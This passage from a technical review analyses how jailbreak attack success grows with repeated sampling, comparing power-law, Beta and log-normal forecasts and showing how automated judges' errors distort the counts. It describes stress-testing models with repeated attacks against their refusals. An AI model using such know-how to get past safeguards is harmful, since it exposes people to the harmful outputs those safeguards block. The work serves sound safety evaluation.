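| Pythia 12B, math | 4.113 | 0.370 | 87% | 6.5-fold |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, jailbreaks | 6.296 | 0.256 | 55% | 15-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreaks | 3.436 | 0.312 | 82% | 9-fold |
| GPT-4o mini, jailbreaks | 3.637 | 0.492 | 96% | 4-fold |

Only a few of these curves get close enough to 100% for the theorem's limit to apply. For Pythia 70M, the fitted b of 0.194 describes a range where the model fails on most problems, so it may not match the exponent of the density near zero.

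The fitted curves also can't be right for the first few attempts. Two attempts at most double the chance of success, because 1 − (1 − p)^2 is never more than 2p, and the same holds for the average over prompts. Yet 12 of the 13 fitted curves imply that ASR@2 is more than twice ASR@1. For Pythia 160M, the fit gives 0.14% at one attempt and 0.44% at two. Brown and colleagues measured 0.27% at one attempt and 57% at 10,000, where the fit gives 61%. The formula summarizes the data reasonably well over four orders of magnitude, but the points don't lie exactly on a line.

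This may also resolve an apparent conflict between the two papers. Brown and colleagues noticed that when they plotted coverage against the logarithm of N, models from one family gave S-shaped curves of similar slope, shifted left or right. A shift alone would change a but not b. In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits, however, b nearly doubles from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. If the true curve bends as in the scaled Beta example, some of this rise could come from which part of the curve each model's samples cover. A weak model's samples cover only the low-success part, so its fitted b would be smaller than a strong model's even if their curves differed only by a shift.

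To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at how the estimated p varied across prompts. For most models, the distribution had a tail of small values that resembled a power law. A Kumaraswamy distribution, which is similar to the Beta, fitted well once they added a parameter for the largest p, which was often only 0.01 or 0.1. They compared the exponent from this distribution with the one from a straight-line fit to the curve. The two agreed closely for the math problems and less closely for the jailbreaks.

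The agreement is good evidence that variation in p accounts for the curves within the sampled range, but weaker evidence about the limit of many attempts. Both exponents come from the same samples, and 10,000 samples cannot resolve values of p far below 10^−4. Schaeffer and colleagues know roughly how many prompts fall in that lowest range, but the shape of the density inside it comes from the distribution they chose to fit. That shape determines how success grows beyond 10,000 attempts, and researchers disagree about whether the power law continues there.

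The jailbreak data have a further weakness, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe in an appendix. Hughes and colleagues sampled each request in batches of 60 and stopped once they had a success or had made 10,000 attempts. A request's p therefore has to be estimated mostly from how many attempts the first success took, which gives only a rough estimate. It's also impossible to tell whether an individual request keeps the same p over many attempts, because sampling stopped after the first batch with a success. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the stopping rule explains the poorer agreement between the two exponents, and suggest a statistical model that allows for it. The math data don't have this weakness, because Brown and colleagues drew all 10,000 samples for every problem.

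### When the power law fails

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was the only model in the jailbreak data that did not follow a power law. Its −ln(ASR@N) fell faster than any straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attacks succeeded on every request within the sampling limit, so there was no group of requests with extremely small p to slow the decline.

Success on every request doesn't by itself show that Llama 3 8B lacks a power-law tail. In the Beta(0.5, 1) example, which has a perfect power-law tail, the expected failure share at 10,000 attempts is 0.89%, or about 1.4 requests out of 159. A random set of 159 requests from that distribution would have a 24% chance of every request succeeding at least once. The distribution of estimated p for Llama 3 8B is better evidence, because it lacks the tail visible for the other models. The theorems don't explain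 why this model's refusals should be so much more uniform.

The power law can fail even if the density near zero does not vanish completely. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, adapts the proof to densities that shrink at least as fast as exp(−c/p^α) near zero, with c and α positive. The failure share then falls at least as fast as exp(−k·N^(α/(1+α))) for some positive constant k. With α = 1, the exponent is proportional to √N, so this bound falls more slowly than the failure rate for a single prompt but eventually faster than any power law. A logarithmic plot of −ln(ASR@N) would then bend downward.

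If some prompts have p exactly zero, the curve bends the other way and flattens. For example, if 5% of the prompts can never produce the behavior, the share of prompts that fail levels off at 5%, and −ln(ASR@N) at about 0.051. Over a limited range of N, this curve can be hard to tell from a power law with a small exponent.

Even without such prompts, the failure share on a fixed test set cannot follow a power law forever. The theorems apply to a continuous distribution of p, but a finite set of requests has a smallest p, and once N is well above the inverse of that value, the failure share falls exponentially. If 159 values of p are drawn from Beta(0.5, 1), the smallest is typically around 2 × 10^−5, so the exponential decline would begin around 50,000 attempts. Long before then, the failure share would depend on a handful of requests, and replacing two or three of them could change the measured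 slope.

### Where the hard prompts come from

The theorems don't explain why real prompt sets should have the density of p values near zero that a power law requires. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers try to include problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to publish a clean power law than an irregular curve. Both would make power laws more common in papers than among arbitrary sets of prompts. The p values for a company's real traffic may be distributed differently, since that traffic is not a benchmark.

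Others have looked for reasons in the models or the problems. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) starts from a statistical model of memorization and derives an "inference loss" that declines as a power law in the number of attempts. Levi found that the model's predictions matched experiments on a simple generative model. He was explaining a pattern that *Large Language Monkeys* had reported three months earlier.

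*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, assumes the formula holds exactly at every N and treats ASR@N as the chance that a random problem needs at most N samples. The logarithm of the number of samples needed then follows a Gumbel distribution with its peak at ln(a)/b and a scale of 1/b. (The paper prints the peak as −ln(a)/b, apparently a sign error.) The largest of many exponentially distributed quantities approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, so the paper suggests that a problem may have several hidden kinds of difficulty, and that the greatest of them determines how many samples the problem takes.

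Unlike the theorems, this account covers the whole curve, including low success rates. But it assumes the formula instead of deriving it from repeated sampling, and with the fitted values of a and b, the formula usually violates the limit on doubling at the first step. The account supports the formula more as a convenient description of difficulty than as a mechanism.

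## Can success at 10,000 attempts be predicted from 100?

If success over a set of prompts grows along a regular curve, a tester can extrapolate from the start of the curve. Published forecasts of a tenfold increase, such as from 100 attempts per prompt to 1,000, miss by about two to five percentage points on average. A hundredfold increase is harder to forecast because success at 10,000 attempts depends on prompts that mostly had no hits in the first 100. The tester has to assume how p is distributed among those prompts, and two reasonable assumptions can give the same forecast at 1,000 attempts but failure shares that differ by a factor of two at 10,000.

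### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues' power law for −ln(ASR@N) is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and they made forecasts by extending that line. They simulated 100 runs by resampling their recorded attempts and fitted a line to each run's results for up to 1,000 attempts. For text requests, the forecasts for 10,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They had made only 7,200 attempts per image or audio request, and the forecast errors at that number were 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for audio. The average error over all models and input types was 4.6 points.

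These errors are small compared with the whole range of ASR, but larger relative to the predicted rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR on text requests was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A power law through those two points gives 63% at 1,000, so the rise from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 is about 15 points. An error of 4.4 points would be more than a quarter of that rise.

The forecasts were accurate for some models with a low final ASR but consistently too low where the final ASR was high. A curve that steepens on the logarithmic plot would cause this. The Beta example from the previous section has such a curve when every p is divided by 100. A line fitted to its values at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts predicts an ASR of 85% at 10,000, but the true value is 91%. In a safety test, underestimating the ASR makes a model look safer than it is.

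A real forecast may also be less accurate than this test suggests. Hughes and colleagues say they resampled from all the attempts made on each request, and the hardest requests had far more than 1,000. If the simulated short runs included those later attempts, they gave a smoother curve than a tester would get by stopping at 1,000.

### Fitting the spread of p

All the points on an ASR curve come from the same hits, so one lucky early hit raises every later point, but ordinary regression treats the points as independent. Kazdan and colleagues argue that the standard fitting methods have statistical flaws that matter most when data are scarce. Instead of fitting the curve, a tester can estimate how p, the chance of success per attempt, varies across the prompts and calculate ASR@N from that.

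Schaeffer and colleagues' distributional estimator fits a distribution of p to the number of hits for each prompt, then derives the power-law exponent from the distribution's shape near zero. Prompts without hits stay in the fit because their p may be small rather than zero. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the estimator cut the relative error in the exponent by about a factor of ten, which is equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples.

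Kazdan and colleagues use a Beta distribution for p. They also give more of the attempts to harder prompts, because a prompt that succeeds on one in three attempts provides almost no information about ASR@10,000.

Feng and colleagues also use a Beta distribution in their method, SABER, and derive a short forecasting formula from it. Let n be the number of test attempts per prompt (in this section only, since n elsewhere means deployment queries). If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, the chance that a random prompt gives h hits in n attempts is

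C(n, h) · B(h + α, n − h + β) / B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed hit counts most probable. For a prompt with no hits, the expression becomes B(α, n + β)/B(α, β), which is the failure share that the distribution implies after n attempts. Every such prompt therefore pulls the fit toward distributions with more small values of p.

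The same expression with N in place of n gives the failure share at any number of attempts:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)) ≈ (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) N^(−α)

The approximation holds for large N and is a power law with exponent α. The tester has already measured ASR@n, so she can divide the formula at N by the formula at n. The constant cancels:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of prompts succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and the fit gives α = 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share of prompts with no success by 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.398, reducing it from 40% to 15.9%, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is 84%. Another tenfold increase in attempts reduces that share to 6.3%, giving a forecast of 94% for ASR@10,000. If α were 0.35 or 0.45, the forecast would be 82% or 86% at 1,000 attempts and 92% or 95% at 10,000.

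### How well SABER did

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on the 159 HarmBench requests, using three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated judges. For each of the 12 combinations they made 10,000 attempts per request, which gave them an accurate value of ASR@1,000. They then applied SABER to 100 randomly chosen attempts per request and repeated this five times.

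SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 rows in the results table.

The baseline is a weak comparison because it estimates each request's p as its share of hits. If a request has no hits in 100 attempts, the baseline sets p = 0 and forecasts that it will never succeed. A request with even one hit gets p of at least 0.01, which makes success within 1,000 attempts practically certain. The baseline's forecast for ASR@1,000 is therefore almost equal to the measured ASR@100. Its 12-point error is roughly the true rise between 100 and 1,000 attempts, most of which SABER predicted.

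SABER also predicted reasonably well from less data. Its error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. When Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution to only 40 of the requests, the error rose to 2.9 points. Their simulations suggest that a tester with a fixed total number of attempts should spread them across many prompts. With α = 0.4, β = 4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts gave the most precise estimate of α.

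The fits for GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by the HarmBench classifier, show why some attack methods overtake others. The ASR@1 column is calculated from α and β.

| Attack method | α | β | ASR@1 | Failure share at 1,000, measured | Failure share at 1,000, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| B | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| C | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 0.03% | 0.29% |

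Method A is the most effective with one attempt and the least effective with 1,000. Feng and colleagues report that B had overtaken A by the 15th attempt. A has the smallest α, which means that many requests almost never yield to it, so its success rate grows slowly. (The paper says at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

The last two columns also show that a small error in percentage points can be a large relative error. The forecast for method C was off by only 0.26 points, but its failure share was about ten times too high. This matters for longer forecasts because the formula multiplies the failure share again at each further step. SABER's forecast of ASR@1,000 was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues list this bias as a problem for future work.

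The Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations, failed in two and was marginal in one. They suggest that the poor fits come from an excess of requests with p near 0 or 1. They also describe a version of the model in which some prompts have p exactly zero. If 20% of prompts in the worked example were like this, ASR could never exceed 80%, so the forecast of 84% at 1,000 attempts would already be too high, and this limit would be hard to detect from a short test.

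### A power law with an exponential factor

The power law requires prompts with p arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, ask what happens if even the safest prompt has some minimum elicitation probability, p_min. Every prompt's chance of failing N times then contains the factor (1 − p_min)^N. With that factor taken out, the rest of the average behaves as before, provided that the share of prompts close to the minimum follows a power law. For large N, the failure share becomes

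1 − ASR@N ≈ CN^(−ν)e^(−μN), with μ = −ln(1 − p_min)

where C and ν are constants. If p_min = 0, then μ = 0 and the ordinary power law returns.

The exponential factor barely matters until N approaches 1/p_min, and then it quickly dominates. With p_min = 10^−4, it is 0.99 at 100 attempts, 0.90 at 1,000, 0.37 at 10,000 and 0.00005 at 100,000. A test with 100 attempts per prompt would not detect the factor. In the SABER example, it would raise ASR@10,000 from 94% to about 98%.

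Halder and colleagues found roughly straight lines on the logarithmic plot for an OpenAI model under attack, but a marked downward bend for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the Llama data, even the safest prompts under attack gave an unsafe output about 10% of the time. Halder and colleagues also built a theoretical model based on the physics of disordered magnets, in which a weak attack produces a power law and a strong attack produces an exponential decline.

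The derivation is sound, but the bend in the data may have other causes. The curves stop at a failure share of about 0.001 because of a numerical limit in the code. In a set of a few hundred prompts, one prompt that always failed would produce a larger share than that, so a failure share of 0.001 can depend almost entirely on the hardest prompt.

Three prompts, with success probabilities per attempt of p = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, illustrate this. The slope is measured on a plot of the failure share against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic.

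| N | Failure share | Part of it due to the hardest prompt | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 35% | |
| 10 | 74.8% | 44% | −0.11 |
| 100 | 42.4% | 71% | −0.25 |
| 1,000 | 12.3% | 99.99% | −0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% | practically 100% | −3.9 |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the failure share falls gradually because the prompts elicit the behavior one after another. After that, only the third prompt is left, and the failure share follows its exponential curve, 0.999^N/3. Adding a fourth prompt with p = 0.0001 would raise the failure share at 10,000 attempts to 9.2%, with a slope of −0.54 over the last step. The exponential decline would begin after about ten times as many attempts. Where this decline begins depends on which prompts the tester included, and a larger sample from the same source would usually contain harder ones.

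### A log-normal spread

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that this effect accounts for the exponential declines in the data, and that the power law is also only an approximation. In his model, p is log-normal across prompts, meaning that ln p follows a normal distribution. The idea comes from physics, where the chance of crossing an energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If the heights vary normally between prompts, ln p does too. The full model has five parameters because it also covers temperature and repeated outputs from the same altered prompt. With one output per altered prompt, the forecast depends only on the mean and standard deviation of ln p.

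A log-normal distribution has fewer very small values than any power law. In Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, −ln p has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. This puts 45% of prompts below p = 0.01, 7.7% below 0.001, 0.31% below 10^−4 and 0.003% below 10^−5. Each tenfold decrease in the threshold reduces the share by a larger factor (6, then 25, then more than 100), whereas under a power law the factor would stay the same. The failure share therefore falls more and more steeply on logarithmic axes as N grows, and the steepness eventually increases in proportion to ln N.

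To test the statistical model, Biroli fitted it to results from five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He used up to 400 harmful prompts and randomly altered the prompt anew for each attempt, tuning the strength of the alterations so that the median prompt had a p of 1% to 5%. For the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, he fitted the distribution to 100 alterations per prompt and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per prompt.

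He measured errors in the base-10 logarithm of the failure share, which gives small failure shares as much weight as large ones. An error of 0.09 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2, and an error of 0.3 means a factor of two. The table gives mean errors between 100 and 10,000 attempts for two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the stricter HarmBench classifier, and for outputs that both flagged.

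| Model | Judge | Log-normal | Beta (SABER) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The log-normal forecast was the most accurate in every row. It also did better on new prompts, when Biroli fitted the distributions to a random half of the prompts and forecast the other half. For the 7B model with Granite's labels, the mean error was 0.10 with the log-normal and 0.23 with the Beta. For the 3B model with the same labels, both did badly, with mean errors of 0.46 and 0.59, because one or two prompts in each half determined the result.

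The experiment also supports including prompts with no hits in the fit. In an earlier version, Biroli fitted each prompt separately and dropped those with fewer than three hits. For the 7B model, that version's error was 0.21 instead of 0.09 with Granite's labels, and 0.22 instead of 0.02 with the labels on which both judges agreed.

Biroli, however, sampled each of the 100 alterations 300 times, so the fit used 30,000 outputs per prompt, not 100, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. That makes it a good test of the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't show how accurate a forecast from so few samples would be. The prompts were also fairly easy by design. A well-protected model might have a median p of 10^−5, and 100 attempts per prompt would then produce few hits to fit a distribution to.

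### How fast does the exponent drift?

Biroli reports that the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The high values must come from the 3B model, since the 7B model's exponent was still below 1 at 3,000 attempts. With Granite's labels, the hardest of the 3B model's 400 prompts had a p of about 1/111, so that prompt increasingly determined the curve beyond roughly 100 attempts. Part of the rise could therefore be the same finite-set effect that Biroli uses to explain the exponential decline.

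The 7B model gives a cleaner test, because no single prompt accounted for more than half of its failure share before 5,000 attempts. The table compares the model's measured exponents with those from two distributions. The log-normal column applies Biroli's formula for the exponent to his fitted mean and standard deviation. The Beta column uses α = 0.905 and β = 52, chosen to match the measurements at both ends.

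| N | Measured, Granite's labels | Log-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.89 |

The exponent clearly changes with the number of attempts, N, which rules out a fixed power law over this range. It doesn't rule out a power law at larger N, because a Beta distribution's exponent also changes until N is well above β. However, the Beta's exponent rises too fast at first and then levels off, while the measured exponent is still rising at 3,000 attempts, which counts against the Beta. The log-normal fits well up to 100 attempts, but beyond that its exponent rises faster than the measured one.

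The log-normal did much better with the stricter HarmBench labels. The measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000, close to the 0.13 and 0.63 given by Biroli's fit. A straight line fitted to the first 100 attempts implies an exponent between 0.13 and 0.28 over the same range. The log-normal is therefore the best description so far of these two models, though its fit depends partly on the judge.

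### What data would decide

Halder and colleagues' minimum probability and Biroli's finite-set effect predict different results for larger prompt sets. If the exponential decline comes from the hardest prompt in a finite set, it should start later as the set grows. If every prompt has p above some p_min, that starting point should get no later than about N = 1/p_min. Biroli drew random subsets of his 400 prompts and found that the decline started later in larger subsets. This supports his explanation for sets of up to 400 prompts, but there could still be a p_min too small to matter in sets of that size.

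The judge's errors could also make p appear to have a minimum. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, every prompt will seem to have a p of at least 0.001, and an exponential decline will start at around 1,000 attempts even if some prompts never elicit the behavior. Biroli's audit found that almost all of Granite's hits on the hardest prompts were false, so testing either explanation requires people to check the hits on those prompts.

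Choosing between the log-normal and the Beta takes both more prompts and more attempts. The two distributions from the exponent table give these failure shares:

| N | Log-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.42% | 0.85% |
| 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.11% |

The log-normal and Beta predictions are nearly indistinguishable up to 1,000 attempts. At 10,000 they differ by a factor of two, but in a set of 400 prompts, the log-normal gives about 1.7 prompts without a hit and the Beta gives 3.4. Biroli observed four, which is slightly closer to the Beta prediction, but the log-normal would also produce four or more about 9% of the time.

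With 10,000 prompts and up to 100,000 attempts on each, the log-normal predicts fewer than one prompt without a hit, and the Beta predicts about 11. The test would take about 4 to 6 million attempts in total, because the tester could stop working on a prompt after its first confirmed hit, and most prompts would need only a few hundred attempts. Biroli's long run used 4 million for a single model. Finding 10,000 prompts would be harder, since even Biroli had only 400.

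## How do mistakes in judging outputs distort the count?

A judge's mistakes hardly change the count of a common behavior, but they can make up most of the count of a rare one. Call an output harmful if it really shows the target behavior. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags, and let s be its sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

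flag rate = sp + f(1 − p)

As a behavior's true rate p falls, the rate of correct flags falls with it, but the rate of false flags stays close to the judge's false positive rate f. If p = 10^−4, f = 10^−3 and the judge catches every real case, 10,000 outputs contain on average one real case and ten false flags, so about one flag in eleven is correct.

| Elicitation probability p | Share of flags that are real, if f = 10^−3 |
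|---|---|
| 10^−1 | 99% |
| 10^−2 | 91% |
| 10^−3 | 50% |
| 10^−4 | 9% |
| 10^−5 | 1% |
| 10^−6 | 0.1% |

False positives also accumulate with repeated sampling. If a prompt never elicits the behavior, the chance of at least one flag in N outputs is still 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false positive rate. With f = 10^−3, that chance is 0.1% for one output, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. With 50 answers per request, it would count 39.5% of requests as successes even if every answer were harmless.

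Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request, so their test needed a judge with very few false positives. A false-positive rate of 2 × 10^−5 would by itself have produced their figure of 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, because about that share of requests would have had at least one sample wrongly flagged. If the rate was the same for every request, it can't have been much higher, or more requests would have had a flag. Plain refusals are probably easy to judge, which would explain such a low rate.

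### Missed hits

A judge with sensitivity s detects a hit with probability sp per output instead of p, so the tester needs about 1/s times as many samples. For p = 10^−4, a 95% chance of detecting at least one hit requires about 30,000 samples with a perfect judge, 60,000 at 50% sensitivity and 100,000 at 30%. For the same reason, the upper bound on p after N samples with no flags rises from 3/N to 3/(sN).

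This assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch every hit. If a prompt elicits only a kind of harmful answer that the judge always misses, extra samples won't help.

False positives raise the count, and missed cases lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that these errors cancel when the behavior's true frequency is p = f/(f + 1 − s), where f is the judge's false positive rate and s is its sensitivity. If the behavior is rarer than that, the flag rate overstates its frequency on average. For a judge with f = 10^−3 and a sensitivity of 90%, the errors cancel at a frequency of about 1%.

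### One set of requests, four success rates

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times without changing the wording. They then used four methods to count the requests with at least one success.

| Method of judging | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | 50% |
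| Informal manual review | about 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automated methods gave a success rate of 0%. Answers can easily pass the phrase check by accident, and some that passed were incoherent text with words from the request. If 4% of answers passed because they contained none of the listed phrases, one answer to each of 50 requests would produce no successes 13% of the time. With 100 answers per request, about 98% of the requests would have at least one answer that passed.

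The last two figures are close, but neither is a reliable benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the Qwen3 judge for this task, and they say the manual review was subjective. Still, 42% is well above zero, so the judge's errors probably don't explain the whole effect of repetition.

The judges differed in how they ranked the attack methods, as well as in how strict they were. In the paper's main comparison of eight methods, one method came first with the phrase check, at 96.0%, and last with the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 final answers this method got from one model, the model had merely restated the request. The classifier gave this method 62.7%, far more than Qwen3 did, but it gave another method 0% where Qwen3 gave 37.3%.

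### A blind audit of two judges

Biroli checked his two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, by labeling 500 outputs from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without seeing the verdicts. He drew them from his run of 10,000 attempts per prompt and left out 37 outputs he was unsure about. The last column shows the harmful share in each sample multiplied by the size of the group.

| Verdict | Outputs in the run | Harmful in the audit | Implied harmful outputs |
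|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Only Granite, 20 hardest prompts | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 60 |
| Only Granite, other prompts | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 20,300 |
| Only HarmBench | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither judge flagged | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,000 |

Only 14% of the outputs Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. But of the harmful outputs that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench 30%.

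Those two percentages leave out the last row, which may matter most. If 3% of the unflagged outputs were harmful, the judges together missed about 119,000 harmful outputs and caught about 29,000. Granite's sensitivity would then be about 17% and HarmBench's about 6%. The estimate of missed outputs depends on three outputs and on a broad definition of harm that includes partial or degraded answers. Its 95% interval runs from about 40,000 to 340,000, but even the low end exceeds the number caught.

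On these figures, about 3.7% of all outputs were harmful, close to the 4.4% that Granite flagged. Granite's overall rate may be roughly right even though six out of seven flags were wrong, because its misses and false positives nearly cancel. They don't cancel on the hardest prompts, where it flagged about 1.4% of outputs and almost all of those flags were false. These prompts determine ASR at large N, so the end of the curve can still be wrong when the average rate is accurate.

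### Does repetition only fool the judge?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger audit, in which people labeled 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged. The outputs came from four open models and five attack methods. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently having swapped the two percentages.)

Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of these outputs. This result doesn't measure their accuracy in ordinary use, because the subset contains only outputs the first judge flagged and leaves out the many refusals it correctly didn't flag.

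On one model, repeated sampling of altered prompts had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. This works if each request counted as a success has one flag, but it lowers the ASR too much if requests have several. With a precision of 22%, ten independent flags would include at least one correct flag 91% of the time.

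*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates the chance that at least one of a request's outputs is a real hit. After this correction, repeated sampling still did much better than a single attempt, because most runs contained several harmful outputs. But the result depends on how precision varies between requests, and a precision averaged over all of them can overstate success on the hardest ones. At the 2% precision of Granite-only flags on Biroli's hardest prompts, ten flags would include a real hit only 19% of the time.

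### Stopping at a false flag

Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged output by hand, so false positives didn't inflate their reported attack success rate. False positives could still lower it, because sampling stopped when the judge flagged an answer. If a reviewer later rejected the flag, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at large N, wrongly suggesting a limit to the attack's success.

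The effect is easy to calculate for a single prompt with p = 10^−4 and a judge with f = 10^−3 and perfect sensitivity.

| Attempts allowed | True chance of a hit | Chance of any flag | Chance that the first flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 66.7% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | practically 100% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 9.1% |

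The third column shows the result of counting every flag. The last column shows the result of stopping at the first flag and then reviewing it. That result never rises above 9.1%, because ten out of eleven first flags are false. At 10,000 attempts, counting every flag gives a figure that is far too high, while stopping at the first gives one that is far too low.

To avoid the plateau, the tester must resume sampling after each false flag, so a reviewer has to be available during the run. In this example, the reviewer would reject about ten flags for every real hit. Hughes and colleagues tried to reduce false stops with automatic filters, such as ones that ignored answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that mostly repeated the request. They leave open whether software could solve the problem without human oversight.

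### What the remedies cost

Reviewing the flags is practical even for quite rare behaviors. With f = 10^−3 and perfect sensitivity, the million samples needed to estimate p = 10^−4 with a relative standard error of 10% would produce about 1,100 flags to read. But the review can't find hits that the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of the hits, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged outputs to find one missed hit.

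Another remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have labeled, then solve the flag-rate equation for p:

p ≈ (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Lee and colleagues use this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and derive confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in f and s. The method works well for common behaviors. In one of their examples, the judge has a 30% false-positive rate and misses 10% of positives, and about 200 labels give an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

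For rare behaviors, the subtraction in the numerator makes the estimate imprecise. The estimate of f from m₀ labeled harmless outputs has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/m₀). With f = 10^−3, reducing that error to 10^−4 takes about 100,000 labels, and the error would still be as large as p. Reading 1,100 flagged outputs takes much less work and gives a better estimate.

With too few labels, the formula can return a negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalog. For one catalog, the paper had only three labels for estimating one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

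*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that labeling outputs from one model and reusing the error rates for others assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. Biroli's fits suggest that these rates differ, even between models in the same family. When he added a uniform false-positive rate for Granite to his statistical model, the best-fitting value was about 0.003 for the 3B model and 10^−4 for the 7B model.

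Requiring two judges to agree removes many false flags, but also many correct ones. In Biroli's audit, 88% of the outputs that both judges flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those that HarmBench flagged. But of the harmful outputs that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 15%, while HarmBench flagged about 30%. A tester who required agreement would therefore need about twice as many samples to find the same number of harmful outputs.

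Agreement between judges also reduces errors less than their separate error rates suggest. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, they would both have flagged about 90 harmless outputs in Biroli's run, but the audit implies that they both flagged about 640. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Testers can grade each output on a scale instead of giving it a single yes or no. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3, partial compliance, as harmful. A tester can then plot a separate ASR curve for each cut-off and show how much of the success comes from partial answers. But human grading takes more work, and automated grades may be unreliable. In the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B, individual judges' scores had no consistent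 relation to the human ratings, and averaging the scores didn't produce a clear one.

### Which conclusions depend on the judge?

Biroli's log-normal distribution fit all three sets of labels: Granite's, HarmBench's and those on which both agreed. The values of p differed greatly between the sets, even though the outputs were identical. The typical p in the table comes from the fitted mean of ln p.

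| | Granite | HarmBench | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model: typical p | 1 in 22 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 7B model: typical p | 1 in 81 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 850 |
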